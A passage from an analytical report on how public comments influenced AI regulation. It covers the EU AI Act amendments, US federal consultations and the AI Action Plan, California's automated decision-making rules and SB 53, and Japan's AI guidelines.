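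Fudan University concluded in April that industry had gained mainly on deadlines, procedures and help with compliance. The final text gave manufacturers more by changing which systems the Act covers. Consultations held before the proposal could not show whether the public supported this wording, because it had not yet been written.

### Was the delay necessary?

The main argument for delay was that companies did not yet know how to comply. The Act sets general requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards were late, and so were official guidance and the national bodies meant to supervise companies or check their systems. A developer might have paid for tests in 2026 and then had to repeat them when the standards appeared.

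This is a good argument for some delay, but it supports the Commission's proposal better than the final law. Under the proposal, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available. KIBV welcomed this conditional start. Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for and give the Commission less discretion. But they chose the latest dates the proposal allowed, so companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

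The opposing argument is that delay rewards those who never wanted the duties. There is some support for this in DIGITALEUROPE's paper, where DIGITALEUROPE presented the pause as a chance to reconsider the Act as well as to finish the standards. Further chances to reconsider it may come before the duties apply. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the digital package as only the first step, with a wider review of EU digital law to follow.

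Even so, opponents may not have caused the delay. The missing standards were a real problem, and even a government that supported every duty in the Act might have postponed some. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act as too demanding and complains that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Companies that wanted the duties repealed did not get what they asked for.

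Still, the delay will have some permanent effects. The high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system released before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The final law confirms that this exemption covers further copies of the same model. For example, a company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, the same tool would have had to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, regardless of when they were released.

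For those private-sector systems, a temporary delay could have the same effect as a repeal. A developer that regularly makes major changes to its product will soon lose the exemption, but one with an older, stable product may keep it indefinitely.

### The guidelines on high-risk systems

The Commission can also affect how many systems the rules cover by explaining what "high-risk" means. It held a targeted consultation on this from 6 June to 18 July 2025. One research group focused its feedback on education and asked for clarification of undefined terms and apparent contradictions (Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit, 2025, *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*). The form had such a short character limit that the group later published a longer version of its answers.

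The Commission then published draft guidelines and took comments for five weeks in 2026. Business groups warned that the draft left legal uncertainty and risked covering too many systems, according to MLex's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. The Commission could remove the uncertainty about a disputed system by stating clearly that it is high-risk, but that would not satisfy a company that wanted the system left out.

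The guidelines were still a draft when the amendment was published on 24 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. It was therefore too early to label the outcome. The late guidance also somewhat weakens the Commission's case for delay, because the Commission was responsible for writing it.

### What now applies to general-purpose models?

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the extra ones for models with systemic risk, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

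Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information from providers, evaluating their models and fining them for breaches. The amendment did not change any of these dates. One likely reason is that model developers could not make the same argument about missing standards, because the Code of Practice had been available since July 2025.

The amendment did remove the Commission's power to formally approve such a code for the whole EU. The reason given in the law is that codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

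## What did comments do to US federal AI policy?

Comments supplied evidence and arguments for several federal reports on AI, but the 2024 election changed policy more than any of them did. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the earlier work. His administration first asked the public for comments more than two weeks later.

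Of the main federal consultations from 2023 to 2025, only one started with a draft binding rule, and the agency had not finished it when the administration changed. The others started with open questions instead of a draft, so most of them have no outcome label.

### Accountability for AI systems, 2023

In April 2023 NTIA asked 34 questions about how to hold companies responsible for harm from their AI systems, especially through audits, assessments and certifications.

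The AI company Imbue, which had submitted a comment itself, analysed the record in *Where are the good policy ideas?* and described a fairly predictable split. Companies generally wanted to regulate themselves or to keep any rules narrow. The payroll company ADP favoured self-regulation in the near term because the field was young and formal requirements might soon be out of date. Johnson & Johnson wanted the government to encourage companies to "find-and-fix" errors instead of penalising them for discovering problems. Non-profits and academics were more likely to want enforceable standards. Three scholars at Washington University in St. Louis argued that audits would not create real accountability without strong consumer and civil rights protections.

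Twenty companies used the phrase "risk-based" to describe regulation in which duties depend on how risky a system is, and all but Imbue favoured it. Imbue argued that this approach favours internal paperwork over legal liability. According to Imbue's *The need for trust*, three-quarters of the comments from individuals called for regulation.

NTIA responded in March 2024 with eight recommendations in its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). Companies got much of what they wanted on method. The recommendations concentrated on high-risk systems and built on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that commenters of every kind had praised. But NTIA also recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed, which goes well beyond self-regulation.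 NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems" (Roll Call, *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, 2024).

An NTIA employee read every comment, and the report has a chapter on points where commenters largely agreed. These include matching duties to risk, making independent evaluation easier and giving the federal government a larger role. The chapter is good evidence that NTIA used the comments, but weaker evidence that they changed its views. NTIA had itself asked about audits and had taken its definition of trustworthy AI from NIST, so commenters were partly endorsing ideas it already had. Some of the recommendations also elaborate on Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, after the comments but before the report.

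Individuals' most common worries, copyright and their own livelihoods, fared worse. None of the eight recommendations is mainly about either.

### Open model weights, 2024

Executive Order 14110 also required NTIA to consult on open model weights. In its July 2024 report, NTIA decided not to recommend restrictions for now. Aaronson's complaint that the report barely referred to the comments is fair for the main text, but the endnotes quote many commenters by name.

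The endnotes also help explain why the report relied so heavily on marginal risk, the extra danger from open weights. GitHub, BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce asked NTIA to consider it, as did a group of civil society organisations and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Several commenters also cited academic work on the subject by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. NTIA could have taken the idea from any of these commenters or directly from the academics, so the phrase doesn't show that industry wrote the report's argument.

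Commenters gave very different estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and their disagreement seems to have been useful. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the delay at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which releases open models, thought it had shrunk from about 28 months to eight to ten months. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. NTIA recommended that the government measure the delay, because that delay determines how long officials have to act before a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone.

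NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring the risks, and either leaving open models alone or promoting them. It chose monitoring and kept the option of adding restrictions later. Supporters of open models avoided new limits but got no promise that the government wouldn't intervene.

Developers of closed models may have liked the result less. Although the consultation was about open models, NTIA recommended that the government encourage audits of some closed models and, where appropriate and legally possible, require them. It reasoned that today's best closed models show what open ones will soon be able to do.

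### The proposed duty to report on the largest models

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a binding rule. The rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required companies to tell the government about the largest models and the computers used to train them.

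The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. It also covered clusters of linked computers capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to reach the model threshold in under 12 days. Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The duty counts as a safety provision because BIS said it needed the information to ensure that the models were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and would be hard for hostile states to misuse.

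Unlike the open calls for views, the proposal gave commenters a specific text to respond to, and BIS had a legal duty to consider their comments. But the law firm Steptoe pointed out that BIS was acting mainly under Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the election, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

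"Dropped" is the closest label, although there is no final text to compare with the draft. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so the new administration could have continued with the rule. The election is enough to explain the outcome, though some commenters may well have objected to the thresholds or the paperwork. To credit the commenters, a researcher would need evidence that BIS would have finished the rule before January without their objections.

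### The Copyright Office's report on training

The US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into AI in August 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments. One of its main questions was whether developers need permission to train models on copyrighted works. Developers generally argued that training is fair use, meaning copying that US law allows without permission. Publishers and artists generally wanted developers to pay for licences.

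The office released a pre-publication version of its report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, on 9 May 2025. It concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. In the office's view, a company goes beyond fair use when it commercially exploits huge numbers of works to produce content that competes with them, especially if it obtained the works illegally. But the office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. Rights holders therefore won much of the legal argument, but developers avoided a recommendation for new legislation.

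The report does not bind the courts. The administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report's release, and she challenged the dismissal in court. The timing alone does not prove that the report was the reason.

### What the Action Plan request asked

The Trump administration had settled the direction of its AI policy before it asked for comments on the AI Action Plan. An executive order of 23 January 2025 committed the government to American dominance in AI. On 6 February, according to NITRD, the administration asked for priority actions to sustain that dominance and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper companies. Tech Brew (2025) noted that Vice President JD Vance had already signalled a move away from "hand-wringing about safety". Commenters could still ask for stricter rules, but only by challenging the request's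 premise.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reviewed submissions that organisations had themselves posted by mid-March. The organisations that wanted a federal law to replace state laws disagreed about what it should contain. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government. The American Bankers Association wanted real standards, arguing that close supervision had helped banks earn trust. The Center for AI Policy wanted legislation aimed at large models that could threaten national security, and considered most smaller systems relatively harmless.

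Other requests were more specific. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Google opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models. Google and OpenAI both asked the government to treat training on copyrighted works as fair use, which the newspaper chain Alden Global Capital and members of the film industry opposed. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted standards for existing harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, as well as for catastrophic risks.

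When the White House published the comments, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in a statement that they reflected Americans' deep interest in AI.

### Which wishes did the White House grant?

The White House released the 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP compared it with the comments from 755 companies, non-profits, academics and other organisations. It separated the actions that matched common requests from those that seemed to come from the administration itself, and listed three common requests that were missing from the plan.

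| Subject | What organisations asked for | What the plan contains | IAPP's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | More AI education and retraining | Tasks for the education and labour departments, among others | Granted |
| Data centres and power | More capacity | A stronger grid, and faster permits partly through weaker environmental rules | Granted |
| Public-private cooperation | Shared data and national standards | Joint work with industry and researchers | Granted |
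| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few | A top priority | From the administration |
| Chips, export controls and military AI | Less than the plan proposes | Top priorities | From the administration |
| State AI laws | In many company comments, a single federal law | Possible limits on federal funding for states with restrictive rules | From the administration |
| Copyright | Action on training, with disagreement about what kind | Nothing | Absent |
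| Privacy | A national privacy law | No new protections | Absent |
| High-risk uses | Some form of guardrail | No clear guidance | Absent |

When a policy includes something commenters asked for, their comments did not necessarily influence it. The administration wanted more data centres anyway, and Biden's order had also supported AI training for workers, so the White House could have included both without reading the comments.

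IAPP lists the funding provision among the ideas that departed from the themes of the comments, but this is debatable because its own review in March found that companies and trade groups wanted federal law to replace state laws. The plan doesn't do that, because only Congress can override state laws in general. Congress had just considered a moratorium on such laws and left it out of a budget bill. The funding provision could be a partial response to companies, a continuation of the dispute in Congress, or both.

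The missing items are more informative, because many commenters wanted something on these subjects that the administration had not already promised. IAPP found that even organisations that shared the administration's enthusiasm for fast development saw some need for guardrails on high-risk uses. The White House did not provide them. That omission is hard to explain as a victory for industry over everyone else, since some of the demand came from industry.

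The other two omissions have different explanations. A national privacy law would need Congress, and the plan contains no legislative priorities. On copyright, the organisations disagreed with one another. Google and OpenAI did not get the endorsement of fair use they had requested, and artists got no protection. But in the speech announcing the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. The lack of federal action also favours developers in practice, because they can continue training while the courts decide.

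IAPP's comparison is useful but hard to check because it uses words such as "numerous" and "frequently" instead of counting requests. A reader can't tell whether 50 organisations or 500 wanted a privacy law. IAPP also filed its own comment. It describes itself as neutral on policy, but an association of privacy professionals is particularly likely to notice when privacy is missing.

The plan is only advice, but on the same day Trump signed three executive orders that bind federal agencies. Popularity among commenters evidently did not decide which ideas became binding. One order sped up permits for data centres, an idea with wide support in the comments, but another dealt with "woke AI" in government, which few organisations had treated as a priority. The third promoted exports of American AI technology.

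### Is the plan closer to what companies said?

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the main topics in the plan with those raised in comments from individuals, academics, the private sector and others. It identifies the topics through topic modelling, in which software looks for words that tend to appear together, such as "grid", "power" and "data centre".

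Individuals expressed strong concerns about AI's effects on life, while the other groups focused more on its development. Karakanta and colleagues concluded that the plan mostly reflects private-sector concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals' concerns are less prominent in it.

Their result fits IAPP's finding on copyright, but like Lake's study of the EU AI Act, it compares subjects rather than positions. A plan with a long passage on export controls would resemble both Meta's and Anthropic's comments, no matter which company's position it favored.

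Topic modelling also cannot show that companies caused the resemblance. The administration had asked about dominance and burdens on business, so companies that answered the question would naturally use much the same vocabulary as the plan, while an illustrator describing lost commissions would not. The case for influence would be stronger if the plan included topics that were common in company comments but missing from both the January order and the request.

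### Weakening or a change of government?

Comparing the 2024 safety proposals with the 2025 plan is not enough to show that public comments caused the proposals to be dropped. NTIA had recommended independent evaluations of high-risk systems, and BIS had proposed mandatory reports on the largest models. The White House then received more than 10,000 comments and published a plan that included neither measure.

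The public comments cannot have caused the biggest change, Trump's revocation of Biden's order, because it came 17 days before the request for comments opened. Companies could have influenced the revocation earlier, through the campaign or in private, but that would not appear in the consultation record. According to IAPP, many organisations used the 2025 consultation to ask for guardrails, so if the comments had any effect on high-risk uses, it should have been to preserve some protection.

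NIST's risk framework does have an older text to compare against. Many organisations wanted to keep the framework, and some wanted NIST to have more power. In the plan, the White House gave NIST a large role but called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. If NIST removes them, the label for this change will be "narrowed", because companies that use the framework will have fewer subjects to consider. The edits are much closer to the administration's stated views than to the requests IAPP describes.

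Commenters most plausibly influenced some of the smaller items. The White House supported research into how AI systems work, so that people can control them better, and more testing of their reliability, even though it had criticised excessive worry about safety. Organisations had made hundreds of recommendations about gathering evidence on AI risks. But officials who cared about national security could have wanted the same measures, and no published document shows why they included them.

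### What has happened since the Action Plan?

In the plan, the White House also called for another consultation. In September 2025 it asked which federal rules, guidance and procedures were needlessly hindering AI, and took comments until 27 October. This request was even narrower than the first, since it was easier to answer for a hospital that found a rule too strict than for a patient who wanted a new safeguard.

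The most prominent step after the September request was an executive order against state AI laws, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. The September request was about federal rules, so the order is not good evidence that the request's respondents got what they asked for. The order continued a policy that was already in the Action Plan and that technology companies had supported since at least March.

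In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national AI framework. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that it would override state laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law. The three-year limit falls short of what companies seeking a permanent national standard had hoped for. A safety group considered the proposal too weak to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

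Congress was still under pressure to act in September. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that they might not do it quickly. Congress had passed narrower laws, such as the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. Much of the rest of federal AI policy was executive orders and advisory documents, which a later president could reverse as quickly as Trump reversed Biden's.

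## What happened when California consulted on binding rules?

California's privacy agency narrowed most of its proposed rules on automated decision-making after businesses objected, and it explained the changes in writing. The state legislature chose lighter duties from the start for developers of the most advanced AI models. Its 2025 law, SB 53, mainly requires them to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it leaves out the independent evaluations that the governor's expert advisers had favoured.

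### The privacy agency's record

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets the agency write binding rules on how businesses use personal information. The rules on automated decision-making cover software that uses this information to make decisions about people, such as whether to reject a job application. The same package included rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* indexes the whole record, which begins with a call for early comments in February 2023. The agency discussed draft rules at three public sessions in May 2024 and published its formal proposal that November. It took comments until 19 February 2025, revised the text in May and took comments on the revision until 2 June. The board adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July, according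 to Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025).

The agency published the comments from both rounds and replied to each type of objection, listing the numbers of the comments that raised it. Outsiders can therefore trace many of the edits much further than they can trace edits to the EU Code of Practice.

Business groups objected to the proposal. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that it conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The American Financial Services Association expressed its members' "strong concerns" in *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025). In *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked the agency to clarify which technology it meant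 and to focus on the riskiest uses.

Others welcomed the rules. Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025), writing for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, thanked the agency for starting the process. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) also published letters from individuals. Two of these, sent a day apart, contain the same attack on "Big Tech's appetite for profiting from our personal info", so the senders probably used a template.

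### What changed in the text?

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* describes each change. The table compares the final text with the November 2024 proposal.

| Provision | Proposal | Final text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered technology | Replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decisions | Replaces or "substantially replaces" them | Narrowed |
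| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare | Narrowed |
| Right to opt out | Also covered some profiling and training | Covered decisions only | Narrowed |
| Notice before use | More detail | Less detail, but must explain what happens to people who opt out | Narrowed and strengthened |
| Notice after an unfavourable decision | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
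| Evaluation of tools that identify or profile people by physical traits | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
| When to assess risks | Included behavioural advertising | Fewer situations | Narrowed |
| Using data when the risks outweigh the benefits | Prohibited | Avoiding this is a goal | Made optional |
| Start of the automated-decision duties | When the rules took effect | By 1 January 2027 | Delayed |

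The new definition of covered technology matters most because it determines whether the other automated-decision duties apply. Under the proposal, a tool that scored job applicants would have been covered if a recruiter relied heavily on the score. Under the final text, it is covered only if the business uses the score without human involvement. To count as involved, the recruiter must understand the score, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If she meets these conditions, the tool is not covered, even if she nearly always follows the score. The agency expects the automated-decision rules to apply to only 5,233 firms, about 10% of the businesses subject to its regulations.

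Even when the rules apply, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to change the decision. It also doesn't have to offer an opt-out from certain hiring and admissions tools, provided they work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The proposal would have required the business to evaluate such a tool first and to adopt policies and training to prevent discrimination. The final text keeps the standard but drops those requirements.

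The agency also reduced what businesses must submit. The proposal called for shortened versions of their risk assessments. Businesses now submit the number of assessments, the kinds of personal information involved and a sworn statement that they completed the assessments. The agency can still demand a full report, but businesses have 30 calendar days to provide it instead of ten business days.

The most important change to the risk assessments removed a direct prohibition. The proposal prohibited a business from using personal information in certain ways if the privacy risks outweighed the benefits. The final text makes restricting such uses the "goal" of an assessment, as the underlying law does. This change is easy to miss in the official explanation because the agency described it as a clarification.

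Most of these provisions would count as "strengthened" compared with the regulations already in force, which had no equivalent rules on automated decisions. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) describes the final package as still among the most significant sets of rules under the privacy act.

### Which comments did the agency accept?

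The agency credited public comments for several of the changes. It said it had narrowed the definition of covered technology because commenters wanted it closer to the rules in other jurisdictions. It also cited comments as a reason for giving businesses until 2027 and for protecting trade secrets. Comments also led to more information for the public, as the agency adopted a suggestion that businesses explain what happens after someone opts out.

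This is stronger evidence of influence than an edit that merely matches a request, because the agency named the request as a reason. But for many other cuts, its only stated reason was to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", a phrase it repeated dozens of times. That doesn't explain why the benefit to businesses justified the loss of protection.

In its replies to the second round of comments (*FSOR Appendix B*), the California Privacy Protection Agency rejected a claim that it could regulate only fully automated systems. It said the law gives it power over automated decision-making technology in general, and that both the original and the revised definitions were within its authority. By its own account, then, it was not legally obliged to narrow the definition. It also described the rules as in line with the efforts of the governor and the legislature, so political pressure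 may have mattered as well as the comments.

Critics of the revision warned that companies would avoid the rules by adding a token human reviewer. Some said this had already happened under a New York City law on hiring algorithms, and said people tend to trust automated recommendations too much. Critics asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied that the duty to analyse a tool's output already included spending the necessary time. This safeguard is weak because the final text sets no minimum review time, so a company can argue that a quick look was enough.

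One commenter wanted the definition to cover only profiling "that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking". The agency officially rejected the request, saying that no clarification was necessary, but then added almost exactly those words.

### What did the changes save?

The agency estimated that the original proposal would cost businesses $9.725 billion over ten years and that the final rules would cost $4.835 billion. These totals cover the whole package:

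| Part of the final package | Cost over ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.44 billion | 71% |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | 13% |
| Automated decision-making | $448 million | 9% |
| Other updates | $328 million | 7% |

The estimated total fell by half, but some of the drop came from a new assumption rather than from edits that lightened businesses' duties. The agency decided that all businesses should already be using a cybersecurity framework to comply with existing law, so it cut the estimated time for every audit.

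The agency raised its estimate of the benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though it had weakened the rules. It expected the gains from preventing cybercrime to build up over time. It did not put a value on protecting people from unfair automated decisions, so these figures cannot show whether narrowing that part of the package was worthwhile.

### The expert report on frontier models

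In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice on regulating AI. Their group published a draft report on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. The report did not endorse any bill, but it favoured more public information, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

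Commenters on the draft disagreed about how far companies could be trusted. Some objected to comparisons with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. Others wanted more disclosures limited to selected recipients, or wanted companies to be allowed to redact them. Several pointed out that the draft did not define "adverse event", its term for the kind of harmful incident that developers would report.

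In the final version, the group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of such events, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. It also acknowledged that mandatory disclosure could raise free-speech problems, mentioned whistleblowers who are not employees, and strengthened its criticism of rules that rely only on the computing power used in training. Commenters had been divided on the last point. The group attributed its revisions to feedback, further review and rapid changes in AI. It did not separate the three, so the record does not show which edits the comments caused.

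### What reached SB 53?

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, amid federal attempts to override state AI laws. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What the report favoured | What SB 53 requires | Result |
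|---|---|---|
| Public information on safety and security | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Enacted |
| Public information on testing before release | Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments | Enacted |
| Public information on data sources and on how people use models | Nothing comparable | Not enacted |
| Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Mostly not enacted |
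| Mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and the public may report them too | Enacted |
| Whistleblower protection, possibly including contractors | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks | Partly enacted |

The gap on data sources is smaller than it looks, because a 2024 California law already required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The gap on evaluation is more serious. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote.

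SB 53 also departs from the report's advice on which companies to cover. The group warned against relying on company size and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small but influential developer. Under SB 53, a smaller developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold must report critical incidents and publish basic information but does not need a safety framework.

Judging by the dates, the report influenced some provisions more than others. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had included whistleblower protection by February 2025, before the draft report appeared. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety information and report incidents, and said he had based them on the report's recommendations. That is good evidence that the report influenced these duties, but it does not show that the 60 or so submissions did, because the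 draft report had already covered both subjects.

### Were disclosure duties easier to pass?

The fate of California's two frontier-model bills suggests that disclosure rules were more likely to become law than restrictions on developers. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it, then signed SB 53 a year later. But the bills differed in other ways too, and SB 53 does more than require disclosure. A large developer decides most of what goes into its safety framework, but once it publishes the framework, it can be fined up to $1 million per violation for not following it.

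The privacy rules fit the pattern less closely. The agency dropped a duty to evaluate certain tools and a ban on some risky uses of data, but still requires businesses to explain their automated decisions. However, it also dropped the requirement for a notice after an unfavourable decision and reduced the information that businesses must send to the agency. It kept a narrower right to opt out, which can force a business to change how it makes a decision.

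Supporters of SB 53 can reply that legislators chose disclosure on its merits. The California report described the science of evaluating AI as immature and favoured policies that would produce better evidence. It cited an index in which major developers averaged only 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that process rules can supply the missing evidence. The California report also argued that companies already have much of this information, so publishing it need not cost much.

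This is a good argument for the disclosure duties but a weaker one for removing the audits. The report warned that transparency is often insufficient without independent checks, and outside audits would also have produced evidence. But commenters had pointed out that few established standards existed for such audits, which is a reasonable argument for delaying the requirement.

The same defence is harder to make for the privacy rules. An employer can test whether a hiring tool works and whether it treats groups of applicants differently. The results would add to what regulators know. When the agency removed the requirement to evaluate such tools before relying on the hiring exception, it said it wanted to simplify compliance for businesses, and it did not argue that too little was known about the risks.

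## What do Japan's consultations show?

Japan's main AI safety duties were voluntary from the first draft, so Japan did not weaken them after consulting the public. Comments had a clearer effect on a 2026 code about intellectual property and training data, which is also voluntary. Officials exempted more companies from the code and made it easier for the rest to refuse some requests, but they also removed an exception for open-source software. Most of the record is in Japanese, and the English titles and quotations here are the writer's translations.

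### Voluntary before anyone commented

Japan's government chose voluntary rules before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) consulted on guidelines for putting AI principles into practice and received 12 comments. One commenter asked what a company would gain by following guidelines with no legal force, and feared that nobody would refer to them. METI replied in *Comments Received on the AI Governance Guidelines* (2022) that it had found binding AI rules across all sectors "not appropriate at present".

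METI and the communications ministry later merged those guidelines with two older sets to create the AI Guidelines for Business, and took comments on a draft in January and February 2024. The two ministries' *Opinions on the Draft AI Guidelines for Business and Responses* lists 47 organisations that took part, including Google, Fujitsu, the US Chamber of Commerce, several publishers and an anime industry group. In its *Opinion on the Draft AI Guidelines for Business* (2024), the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group, asked officials to check that the guidelines did not amount to excessive regulation.

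The ministries issued the first version in April 2024. *AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.0* (2024) says they revised the draft in light of "public comments and other input", a phrase that doesn't show which edits the comments caused. The guidelines' advisory status was settled before the consultation and did not change, so its label is "kept".

The AI Promotion Act of 2025 demands very little of companies. One Asia Lawyers' *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026) counts 28 articles, only one of which is really addressed to companies, and no penalties. The public consultation before the Act concerned an interim report by government advisers, not the bill. It closed on 23 January 2025, and the advisers finalised their report 12 days later. The Cabinet Office's *AI Bill, Points Raised and Responses* (2025) shows that officials were already correcting the bill's wording after a review by 20 January.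 Comments could still have affected details, but it was late to change the basic design.

A study of preference attainment that started from these drafts would find that industry gained nothing on safety duties, because the government was already offering what many companies wanted. Those who asked for a change wanted penalties and did not get them. Industry could still have had influence earlier. The advisers behind the interim report included people from Fujitsu, the business federation Keidanren and a software association, as well as a consumer group, according to the advisers' *Summary of Proceedings* (2025).

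### A week to comment

The Act calls for a basic plan that sets government priorities and for guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. The Cabinet Office held only brief consultations on both.

| Text | Days open | Comments | From individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guidelines for Business, 2024 | 31 | 3,947 | 89% |
| Interim report before the Act, 2024–25 | 28 | 4,557 | 93% |
| Outline of the first basic plan, 2025 | 7 | 603 | 72% |
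| Outline of the guidelines under the Act, 2025 | 7 | 352 | 85% |
| Draft guidelines under the Act, 2025 | 7 | 377 | 82% |
| Draft of the second basic plan, 2026 | 5 | 8,774 | 98% |

The four short consultations were voluntary, so the legal minimum of 30 days did not apply. In its *Opinion on the Draft AI Guidelines* (December 2025), JANE complained that a week was too short to gather industry's views and asked for about a month. The following June, the Cabinet Office allowed only five days for the second basic plan, and JANE repeated its complaint in its *Opinion on the Draft AI Basic Plan* (2026). Business groups evidently do not get everything they ask for, even when the government could easily grant it.

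Individuals sent 8,621 comments on the second plan despite the short deadline. The Cabinet Office's *Results of the Call for Opinions on the Draft AI Basic Plan* attributes only 153 comments to organisations, fewer than the 171 they sent on the outline of the first plan. A short deadline is probably harder for organisations, which often have to consult their members before they write.

Comments may have strengthened the guidelines under the Act. Between the November outline and the December draft, officials added material on the sources of training data, technology for identifying AI output and the role of affected groups. A commenter quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Results of the Call for Opinions on the Draft AI Guidelines* welcomed these additions and said it had asked for them at the outline stage. But a draft nearly always contains more than an outline, so officials may have planned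 to add them anyway.

Some commenters went further and wanted to require companies to use technology that identifies AI output, whereas the draft asked them to do so "as necessary". In its *Opinion on the Draft AI Guidelines* (2025), the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association objected to a similar qualification in the draft, which asked for disclosure as far as "technically possible". The association wanted officials to delete those words and ask only whether disclosure was necessary.

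The government adopted the guidelines on 19 December, eight days after comments closed. In its summary, the Cabinet Office said it would use the opinions "as a reference" for the guidelines and for future policy. It used almost the same sentence in its summaries of the other three short consultations. This wording does not commit officials to any action, though the Cabinet Office also published replies to selected comments.

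### The copyright guidance

The Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance on AI and copyright drew far more comments, roughly 25,000. The consultation ran from 23 January to 12 February 2024, according to the software information centre SOFTIC (2024), and an advisory subcommittee completed the final text 32 days after it closed.

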